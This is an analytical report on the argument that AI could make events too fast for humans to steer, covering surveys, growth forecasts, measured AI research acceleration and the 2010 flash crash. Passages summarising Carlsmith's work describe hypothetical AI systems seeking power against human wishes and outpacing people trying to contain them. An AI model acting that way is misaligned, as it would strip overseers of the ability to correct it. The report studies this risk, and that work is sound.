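# Loss of control via speed: the argument that AI could make events too fast for humans to steer

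## The argument and how people rated it

"Loss of control via speed" is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make events move too fast for people to steer, with results that might be as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* counts both human extinction and a drastic limit on human influence over the long-run future as existential risks. The second is especially relevant here because people could lose their say over the future while remaining alive and even comfortable.

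AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, is best known for a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace has run four times since 2016. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, and AI Impacts reports a median estimate of at least 5% for the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparable. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed the existential-risk point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

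The speed argument (short for "loss of control via speed") comes from a later and much smaller project. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) presents each argument as a few numbered premises followed by objections. The speed argument is the fourth. The first and most familiar is that people will build capable AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare, and the last is an appeal to expert opinion. Grace and Young don't claim that the ten are independent. Some describe the same route to the same disaster using different concepts, so they can't simply be added up.

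### The four premises

Put briefly, the speed argument runs like this:

1. Progress in AI brings very rapid change, in AI itself, in other technologies and in society at large.
2. The faster things change, the less control people have over them, because people need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. The events that matter could speed up until human choice plays almost no part in them.
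4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

The phrase about random choices in premise 2 is central to the argument. Someone who has to pick between two options before learning anything about either might as well toss a coin. They still make a choice, in a sense, but it no longer connects the outcome to what they want. AI Impacts' longer treatment, *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, by Grace, Young and Josh Hart, describes the relevant kinds of control. They are mostly the ordinary ways people keep things safe: spotting a problem while it is small, changing course, seeing trouble coming and preparing for it, and understanding a situation before acting on it. All of these take time. This report uses "response time" for the total time people need to notice a problem, understand it, decide and act. On this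 account, people lose control when events take much less time than that.

Premise 1 has a stronger and a weaker version. In the blog post, advances in AI "will" produce very rapid change, while in the longer wiki page, which is still marked as incomplete, they "may tend to". The difference is large, but it matters less because premise 3 is only a claim about what *could* happen. Someone who accepts the stronger wording of every premise has granted only that events might move too fast for humans to steer, and that things would probably go badly if they did. This shows that there is a risk but not how large it is, so two people could accept the argument in full while one puts the chance of disaster at 1% and the other at 50%.

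Unlike the other three premises, which are about pace, premise 4 connects a loss of control to a catastrophe through the requirement that people stay involved *continuingly*. It is not obvious that rules people write in advance and then leave to run would meet this requirement.

### What exactly speeds up

"Speed" could mean several things, and AI Impacts lists four versions on which the argument might work:

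- AI systems act much faster than the people whose work they take over.
- Developers produce new AI systems much faster than anyone produced earlier technologies of similar importance.
- AI systems produce other new technologies, such as weapons, much faster than comparable ones arrived in the past.
- Technological change alters society much faster than it used to.

One version can be true while another is false. An AI system that negotiates a contract in two seconds is too quick for its owner to interrupt, even if AI technology barely changes from one decade to the next. AI could also advance at a startling rate while each new system works at a human pace. (The second version includes what writers on the subject call "takeoff", which is how quickly AI might pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it.) The versions also differ in how long people need to respond. A supervisor at a screen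 needs seconds or minutes in the first version, while courts, schools and legislatures need years in the fourth. So evidence that people lose control in one version is not automatically evidence about the others, and anyone who hears the argument should probably ask which version is meant.

The third version closely resembles another argument in the list, "catastrophic tools", which holds that AI will speed up the development of dangerous technologies and make them available to more people. Grace and Young illustrate that argument with Leo Szilard, who saw in 1933 that nuclear chain reactions might be possible, five years before the discovery of fission. Both arguments depend on AI speeding up technology, but in the catastrophic tools argument the danger is that the weapons exist and many people can get them, while in the speed argument it is that they arrive before anyone has worked out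 how to live with them.

Two analogies illustrate the speed argument. The first is the video game Tetris, in which the player fits together blocks that fall faster as the game goes on. With less time to react, the player makes worse moves and eventually loses. Grace and Young suggest that human responses to an accelerating world might likewise become less and less appropriate, perhaps until people have no relevant control left. The second analogy is a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car travels before the driver reacts. Even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to press them.

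In the Tetris analogy, the decline is gradual and spreads over hundreds of small decisions, none of which loses the game by itself. The car analogy has a single event and something like a threshold, because braking only helps if the driver sees the obstacle early enough. Neither analogy involves an opponent. The blocks late in a game of Tetris are the same shapes as the blocks at the start, and are no more difficult in themselves. This lack of an opponent is the most distinctive feature of the speed argument. The argument doesn't need AI systems that have bad goals or deceive anyone, and it could apply to AI that does just what its users ask.

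### Speed and inferiority

The most similar argument in the list is "loss of control via inferiority", in which AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, and people hand most decisions over to them and so lose control of the future. Grace and Young illustrate it with the coronation of Henry VI, who became king of England as a small child. A child monarch has official power but may find it hard to act in his own interests because his advisors are so much more competent.

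Both arguments conclude that people would no longer be in charge, and both assume that a future without human control would probably be bad. They differ in whether more time would help. It would help the Tetris player, who could play well again with the same skill if the game slowed down. It would do little for the child king, who could deliberate over a treaty for a month and still depend on what the advisors told him. Similarly, AI that reasons no better than an ordinary person, but a thousand times faster, would fit the speed argument and, on the face of it, not the inferiority argument. The reverse would hold for AI that is much wiser than any human in a world that changes at today's pace.

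A reader complained under the AI Impacts blog post that a classification of risks is only useful if it shows how the remedies differ. The remedies for speed and inferiority do differ. Slowing events down or shortening the human response time directly addresses the problem of speed, while the problem of inferiority requires some way for people to judge advice that they could not have produced themselves.

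In practice, the speed and inferiority arguments overlap. AI Impacts describes the first version of the speed argument, in which AI acts faster than the people it replaces, as a form of loss of control through AI's superiority. That seems right, because being quick is one way of being better at a job. An employer who lets software make a decision because it can do so in a millisecond has handed over that decision for the reason the inferiority argument predicts. The speed argument adds the most in its other three versions, which concern the pace of technology and society.

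### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone has made this argument, at least under this name. While the list was in preparation, Young posted a *Request for AI risk quotes* because the compilers were struggling to find proponents of five of their arguments, including speed. The post summarized the speed argument as the claim that things that "might otherwise go well" will go badly because they are happening so fast. The other four arguments were inferiority, destructive competition among many AI systems, the argument that large impacts mean large risks, and the argument that people don't understand how AI systems work inside. When the list appeared, it named three supporters for inferiority but only one for speed, Joe Carlsmith, for a passage from 2021.

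Carlsmith's claim there is narrower than the four premises. He discusses "warning shots", early AI failures that are serious enough to alarm people but still recoverable. If highly capable AI agents that understand their strategic situation are developed very soon after the first significant warning shots, researchers and decision-makers have less time to absorb the evidence and act on it. Carlsmith calls this "one of the worrying features" of scenarios where AI abilities rise very rapidly.

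That covers one mechanism (learning from early failures) in one of the four versions of speed (the development of AI itself). The threat is also different, because Carlsmith's 2021 report concerns AI systems that seek power against human wishes. It splits the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities to get roughly 5% by 2070, a figure he later raised to more than 10%, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a condensed version of the report. There, speed makes a bad situation worse. It does the same at a later stage in a second condensed version, *Summary: existential risk from power seeking AI*, where people trying to contain a misbehaving system are at a greater disadvantage if its abilities grow over hours or days rather than months or years. Neither version describes speed as a threat to people whose AI is well behaved.

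Grace and Young are open about how loose the attributions are. Young put an 80% probability on each listed person having endorsed the relevant argument at the time of the quotation, and the blog post's heading describes them only as people who "have favorably discussed" it. It seems fairest to treat the general speed argument as the compilers' own reconstruction of a worry that other writers mention in passing. This doesn't make the argument weaker, since people who worry about pace may have found it more natural to include the point in an argument about misaligned AI than to defend it separately. But it does mean that there is no standard defense to consult, and that the four premises, each one sentence long, are nearly the whole published case.

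### The survey

Grace and Young ran a poll to see whether the public would also find the arguments they considered weakest unconvincing. Grace published the results in September 2024 in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They came through Positly, Clearer Thinking's online recruitment platform, and the only requirement Grace recalled setting was that they be in America.

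Participants first gave their P(doom), the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each then read one of eleven arguments, said whether it made sense and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their P(doom) again. Ten were the arguments in the list. The eleventh was a control with the same introduction as the others, announcing an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument itself was only that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

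Every argument, including the control, averaged between 2 and 3 on the 1 to 5 scale. After reading, 20% of participants in the main round raised their P(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. Excluding the control, the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the starting average of 24% and median of 11%.

Speed was one of the three arguments that raised P(doom) the most. The other two were catastrophic tools and "human non-alignment", the worry that AI could give some people the power to impose a future that most others would hate. Grace describes all three as being about normal human processes getting out of hand. The arguments about dangerous new agents (AI as a second species, AI with bad goals, and inferiority) ranked below them. The arguments the authors thought weakest ranked roughly lowest, except that expert opinion came last.

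If that order is real, the argument for which the compilers could barely find a proponent moved the public more than the one that Carlsmith, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky are known for. One possible reason is that most people have experienced events getting ahead of them but have never met an agent much smarter than any human.

But the ranking may well be due to chance. Grace called the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful analysis or error checking. If the 500 participants were divided evenly among the eleven arguments, about 45 people rated each one. At the overall rates, about 9 of those 45 would raise their P(doom) and 7 would lower it, so an argument's place in the ranking depends on about sixteen people. Chance could easily turn the 9 into 5 or 13. Individual answers could also be erratic. One participant scored an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their P(doom) from 26% to 0%.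 In a group of 45, that one answer lowers the average by almost 0.6 percentage points, nearly half the average rise across the whole survey. Even the overall rise is uncertain. If the arguments had no effect and people were merely inconsistent, a split at least as uneven as 100 up and 75 down would still occur about one time in fifteen.

The control result is a bigger problem than the sample size. The control, an argument about AI making music, ranked third from the bottom in raising P(doom), which is about where it should be, though two genuine arguments did worse. But on the 1 to 5 scale it ranked third from the top, ahead of eight of the ten arguments for existential risk. Participants may have been rating whether they believed the statements, and it is easy to believe that AI will make a lot of music. If so, the scores are weak evidence about whether anyone took the speed argument as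 a reason to worry.

The probabilities also have problems, because they depended heavily on whether participants answered with a slider, a text box or buttons for ranges such as 5 to 25%. People who used the slider changed their estimates much more, in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who used the buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Young guessed that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1 to 5%" made small answers seem acceptable.

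Something similar may explain why expert opinion came last. The text of that argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and a reader of the post pointed out that people who started with a higher figure might have moved toward it. The median starting figure was 11%, so more than half of them probably started above 5%. If so, expert opinion came last partly because its text included a number, and speed, whose text had none, ranked one place higher for a reason unrelated to its persuasiveness.

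There is some evidence that arguments about AI risk can shift opinion by more than noise. In an earlier experiment, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, participants who read a long essay about AI risk changed their overall views by about half a point on a ten-point scale. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later, and all the essay groups still differed significantly from a control group. However, participants in Grace and Young's poll read only a few sentences.

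Grace and Young also put a poll under each argument in the blog post so that readers could vote on which ones were compelling. The voters were self-selected, and they may not all have answered the same question. One voter commented at AI Impacts that they couldn't tell whether the polls asked if existential risk is possible or if it is likely. They had assumed "likely" and often voted no. That ambiguity might decide the vote on the speed argument, because its premise 3 contains the word "could".

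The clearest effect in the exercise came from showing people counterarguments, rather than from which argument they read. At first Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, as they do in the blog post. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their P(doom), 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would arise by chance only about one time in eighty. Many of those who lowered their P(doom) also said they found the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, P(doom) rose overall. The main round was one of the rounds without counterarguments, so the people who put speed in the top three had read the case for it but neither of the objections listed under it in the blog post: that AI may also speed up human participation, and that very rapid change may not come.

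## Whether AI will make events much faster

Premise 1 of the speed argument is a forecast that progress in AI will bring very rapid change. Most writing on that forecast concerns AI improving itself, an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing the work of improving AI.

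### Takeoff

Good's argument leaves open how long the explosion would take. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three possible speeds for such a takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom cared about the duration because it affects what people could do in the meantime. In a slow takeoff, governments could debate the problem, try a response and correct it, but in a fast one people would have to rely mostly on what they had prepared beforehand.

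In Bostrom's account of takeoff speed, the rate at which a system improves equals the skilled effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. AI that works on AI adds to the effort, but the difficulty also rises because the easy improvements run out first. An intelligence explosion happens only if effort grows faster than difficulty, and much of the later disagreement is about whether it would.

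A fast takeoff would make premise 1 true, but the premise could be true without one. A twenty-year takeoff is slow by Bostrom's standard, but it would feel very fast to a legislature that needs five years to pass a law and see whether it works. Enough AI systems could also speed up other technologies without ever going far beyond human ability. So even if AI couldn't go from human level to godlike in an afternoon, that would do little to weaken the speed argument.

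### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a case for rapid change that doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. It rests on growth rates. Research effort drives technological progress, and the world's research effort currently grows by less than 5% a year, because the supply of human researchers grows slowly. AI research effort, which they measure by the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution, grows far faster. They get its growth rate by multiplying two trends:

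- The cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls about 10-fold a year. Their main evidence is that matching the late-2022 model GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) at first and about $0.04 less than three years later.
- The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year.

Together, these trends would allow the number of AI workers of the same ability to grow about 25-fold each year. For now, that growth adds little to total research effort because AI contributes so little of it. The effect becomes significant around parity, when AI research effort equals human research effort. The table shows the calculation, with human effort set to 1 at parity and growing 4% a year.

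| Time | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth in total over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year before parity | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 8% |
| Parity | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 | 2-fold |
| One year after | 1.04 | 25 | 26 | 13-fold |
| Two years after | 1.08 | 625 | 626 | 24-fold |

By the second year after parity, total research effort is growing at almost the AI rate, and human researchers hardly affect it. In the row before parity, AI contributes only 4% of the total, and the total has grown 8% in a year, which most people would not find alarming. If the model is roughly right, anyone who waits for the acceleration to show up in the total will have about a year's notice.

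Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because later discoveries tend to be harder than earlier ones and researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects and calculate that a century of progress at the recent pace would fit into a decade if total effort grew about 600-fold in that time, which is slightly less than doubling every year. At the growth rates in the table, a 600-fold increase would take a little over two years.

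They don't assume that such growth would last. In their conservative scenario, power shortages stop training runs from getting any bigger once AI reaches parity, and efficiency improves more slowly than it does now. AI research effort then grows 5-fold a year, which is still a 10-million-fold increase in a decade. They also raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, to allow for physical experiments and equipment that AI can't speed up as easily. Effort would need to grow only about 2.5-fold a year after parity, instead of 25-fold, to meet that requirement in ten years. This wide margin is the best feature of the argument.

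The 4%, 2.5-fold and 10-fold figures are rough estimates of recent trends. The rest of the argument is extrapolation. It depends on the trends continuing until parity, on parity coming at all (MacAskill and Moorhouse think it fairly likely within a decade or two), and on a million-fold increase in effort still having effects like those of the much smaller increases economists have studied. The 10-fold figure is also less reliable than it looks, since it comes largely from the falling price of answering test questions, which is a different kind of work from research.

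Parity probably matters most. It requires AI systems that can collectively do almost all of the cognitive work in research, and the share left to people limits the speedup. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work on a project instantly, while people have to do the remaining tenth at their usual speed. The project finishes ten times as fast, which is exactly the speedup needed to fit a century of research into a decade, and adding more AI researchers can't make it any faster. If people have to do a fifth of the work, the limit is five times.

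MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to this kind of worry that progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance much faster while drug trials take as long as ever. That seems right, but it makes "a century of progress" less familiar than the phrase suggests, because the last century produced antibiotics, jet aircraft and power grids as well as theorems.

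The growth argument doesn't require Good's feedback loop, although the loop would make everything faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI research on AI software would produce accelerating progress. For that to happen, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance, many times in a row. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles performance, but the second improves it only 1.5-fold and the third by less, progress will surge and then slow.

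### AI research done by AI

Since 2025, AI companies have published measurements of AI's contribution to building AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports figures for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

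OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned which tasks agents are good at, the success rate would rise even if the agents didn't improve. Completing tasks also doesn't show that agents have good ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, staff credited people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

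The change was even steeper at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The measure depends partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason not to rely on the exact number.

These figures describe how much of the work AI does, but supporting Premise 1 requires evidence that the results come faster. The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on a small team's 11-week examination of internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier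 rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

That estimate is uncertain for several reasons. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The investigation was not a controlled experiment. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. The acceleration is also much easier to see when the data include unreleased models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace.

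A factor of about two may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies something much larger for the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. AI ability grows through bigger training runs and better software. Suppose software normally supplies half of the growth. If training runs grow no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for the whole to double. If it normally supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.
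2. Better software takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't grow any faster, labor has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a software speed-up of 2 to 3, which means 4 to 9 times as much labor.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster, so the required figure rises over time. Cotra's guess for the present is about 10.

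Anthropic staff have informally reported a productivity gain of about 12-fold, although people often judge their own productivity poorly. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

On Cotra's assumptions, a company can make its researchers about ten times as productive and get only twice the progress, because experiments still need computing power. Critics of the intelligence explosion have long predicted this kind of bottleneck. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether it will hold. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

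Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so, as Lorica notes, it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents an earlier acceleration, around the release of the first "reasoning" models in 2024, and warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Many of a society's most important decisions lack easily verified answers.

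### Why society might not speed up

"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known reasons to doubt premise 1. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organizations changing how they work. A new model may appear every few months while hospitals, banks and courts take years to decide what they can trust it with. They compare AI to electricity, where factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around many small motors and retrained their workers. They expect AI adoption to be slowest where errors are most dangerous, because of regulation and caution.

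This is a serious objection to the claim that *society* will change very rapidly, but a much weaker one to the claim that AI development will, since an AI company can adopt its own tools immediately and has a strong incentive to. The objection also assumes that organizations are free to delay adopting AI. A company whose competitors have all adopted it may not be, and an army that delays does not slow down another army's drones.

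Katja Grace, who later helped write the speed argument, called the speed of intelligence growth ambiguous in "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (2022). She thought a feedback loop in which AI improves AI was plausible, but not necessarily fast. Many feedback loops are slow, and people have used computers to design better computers for decades. The measurements from 2026 partly resolve this doubt by showing that a loop of some strength now exists inside at least one company, though nobody has shown that it grows stronger with each turn.

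*Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher's reply to Grace and Young's list, objects that "very rapid" is very vague. A few months might be fast for legislation, but people can make many decisions faster when they have to. The researcher accepts that faster events are harder to control, but sees the real danger in the extreme case where AI becomes superintelligent almost at once and is also misaligned. The researcher considers a takeover within minutes of deployment extraordinarily unlikely.

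The complaint about vagueness is fair. The natural fix is to call a change "very rapid" when it happens faster than the people who have to deal with it can respond. By that definition, changes much slower than a takeover in minutes can still be dangerous. A change that takes three years is too fast for an institution that needs five to respond. The reply's extreme case also involves misaligned AI, which the speed argument doesn't require.

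### Forecasts

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse allowed a decade or two for AI to reach parity with all the world's researchers. A later extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives earlier dates for research at one AI company. Todd extended Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Automating one company's research requires much less than matching all the world's researchers, so the two forecasts may conflict less than their dates suggest. Both also concern *when* AI takes over research, whereas premise 1 depends on how fast things change once it does, although a later start gives people longer to prepare.

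AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about how much AI might speed up technological progress. In the 2023 survey, most respondents gave at least an about even chance of being broadly correct to the argument that, with AI systems doing nearly all research and development, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The 2022 survey asked how soon after human-level AI a dramatic acceleration would come, such as a tenfold increase in the rate of global technological improvement. The median answer was a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within thirty. The researchers seem to find a dramatic acceleration likely but an immediate one unlikely. However, their expertise is in AI, and the pace of progress depends at least as much on how factories, laboratories and governments work.

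Nearly every forecast here also assumes that AI companies will keep developing AI as fast as they can, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for them to slow down.

Of the four versions of speed, faster development of AI itself has the best evidence. METR has measured an acceleration by a factor of about two, though only at one company and on one kind of task. Few people dispute that AI systems act faster than the people they replace when they can do the job, but OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person a few hours. The case for a general acceleration of technology depends on MacAskill and Moorhouse's extrapolation past parity. A rapid transformation of society has the weakest evidence, because it requires everything that the general acceleration does and also requires organizations to adopt AI much faster than they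 adopted electricity.

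## How speed reduces human control, and what flash crashes show

Premise 2 of the speed argument is that people lose control as events get faster, and premise 3 is that events could become so fast that human choice hardly matters. Both ideas appear in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but thought they might do so only long after it had finished its task. Their criticism would then come too late to be useful, even if the machine was no more intelligent than they were.

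Wiener gives the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. He also describes locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the patient can't stand because he can't feel the position of his limbs. A person with a working off switch has a similar problem if they don't know when to press it. Wiener also imagines a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

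Wiener was most worried about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people can't intervene before it is complete. He concluded that people who use such a machine had better be sure they have given it the right purpose. For Wiener, speed is dangerous largely because it stops people from correcting a mistake about goals, whereas Grace and Young's version of the argument doesn't require such a mistake. His word "irrevocable" also adds a condition that their premises 2 and 3 lack, which matters because a fast mistake is much less serious if people can undo it afterwards.

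### Response time against growth

A car moving at 30 meters a second (about 67 miles an hour) travels 45 meters before braking starts if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If an obstacle is 40 meters away, better brakes won't help. At twice the speed, the car travels 90 meters before braking starts.

Delay does more harm when a problem compounds. Suppose a problem doubles every week and people take four weeks to respond. The problem will be 16 times larger when their response takes effect, so a response designed for the original problem will probably be far too small. If the problem doubles twice a week, it will be 256 times larger. Doubling the growth rate squares the multiple, whereas doubling the car's speed only doubled the distance.

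| Response time | Problem doubles every two weeks | Problem doubles every week | Problem doubles twice a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 times larger | 4 times | 16 times |
| 4 weeks | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 8 weeks | 16 times | 256 times | 65,536 times |

The same numbers recur in the table because the multiple depends only on how many doublings fit into the response time. This gives premise 2 a fairly definite meaning: events are too fast for people when the response time is several doublings long. People can also fully offset a doubled growth rate by responding twice as quickly. Real problems rarely double for long because they run out of room to grow, so the largest figures mainly show how much small delays can matter.

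The calculation assumes a single response. People usually keep adjusting, and control engineers have studied how delay affects that too. In the simplest case, a problem of size *x* grows at rate *a*, and a controller pushes back with strength *k* in proportion to the size it had a time *τ* ago:

*x*′(*t*) = *a* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *τ*)

The push has to be stronger than the growth, or the problem keeps growing. But because the controller works from old information, it keeps pushing after the problem has gone and overshoots in the other direction. With a long enough delay, any push strong enough to beat the growth produces swings that get larger each time. *PID Controllers for Time-Delay Systems* (2005), a textbook by Guillermo Silva, Aniruddha Datta and Shankar Bhattacharyya, covers this case. No choice of *k* brings the problem under control unless *a* times *τ* is less than 1.

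For a problem that doubles every week, *a* is about 0.69 per week, so the delay must be shorter than about ten days. People who need four weeks to respond could stabilize a problem only if it takes more than about 19 days to double. A controller that also reacts to how fast the problem is changing can tolerate up to twice the delay, and one that predicts the problem's future size can tolerate more if its predictions are good.

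This equation is only an illustration, since no legislature responds in strict proportion to last month's figures, and people can often predict growth well enough to allow for it. But it suggests that control can fail abruptly. As growth speeds up, a controller that has coped well may cross a threshold beyond which stronger corrections make things worse. The Tetris analogy doesn't capture this, because play in Tetris deteriorates gradually.

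Safety engineers look for such delays in each part of a system. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt a method that treats a system as a loop. Sensors report what is happening, a controller compares the reports with its model of the process and chooses an action, and actuators carry it out. They point out that a system may become unsafe even if every AI component works exactly as its developers trained it to. In the earlier work they review, loss of control can happen instantly or take years.

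People can also keep the formal power to decide while losing the time to use it. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, describes an electricity-grid operator whose AI assistant recommends something plausible but unsafe because an attacker has tampered with its sources. The operator is short of time, lacks information and is tired of alerts, and so may simply accept the recommendation, in which case human approval adds little safety. The review's criteria for judging whether AI is safe to use in such systems include the time between detecting a failure and containing it.

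### The compressed century

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century's progress in a decade, based on the growth of AI research. To show what that pace might do to decisions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

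The danger comes from technology speeding up while human thought and conversation do not. If they also sped up tenfold, the pace wouldn't matter, because the same history would just play out faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining that technology advanced at its actual pace, but everyone was awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions with fixed schedules would have similar trouble. At ten times the historical pace, a four-year presidential term would contain forty years of technological change.

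The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days partly because ships had to sail and crews had to prepare missile sites, and partly because leaders took time to think and exchange messages. Faster technology shortens the first kind of delay. It also shortens the second if the machinery forces leaders to decide by a deadline, but not if they can agree to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with faster progress, not that faster progress is worse overall.

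### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Financial markets provide real examples of speed reducing human control, because computers there have traded faster than people can follow for about two decades. The best known example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. A flash crash is a steep market fall and recovery within minutes, driven largely by automated trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the 2010 crash together and released their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

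At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The program therefore sold faster when trading increased, even if it increased because the price was collapsing.

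Other automated traders bought many of the contracts at first, but they had little capacity to hold them. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini transaction from that day and the three before it. They found that high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the company wanted to sell. By 2:45:28, buyers' standing orders had fallen to under 1% of their level at the start of the day.

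At that moment the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, under a preset rule that stops trading when a chain of automatic orders would move the price too far. For the E-mini, the limit was 6 index points, or roughly half a percent. Prices stabilized when trading resumed and soon began to recover. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

Shares took longer to recover. Major indices were already down more than 4% that day when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which reproduces the regulators' summary. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000.

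The five-second pause covered only the E-mini, which trades on one exchange, whereas US shares trade on many. According to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of the falling stocks, but orders went to other venues and prices kept dropping. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent more than two minutes after the futures pause. CME Group had an interest in contrasting its own rule with those of the stock exchanges, but the contrast matters for any plan to halt a fast process, because a halt in one place may just move the activity somewhere else.

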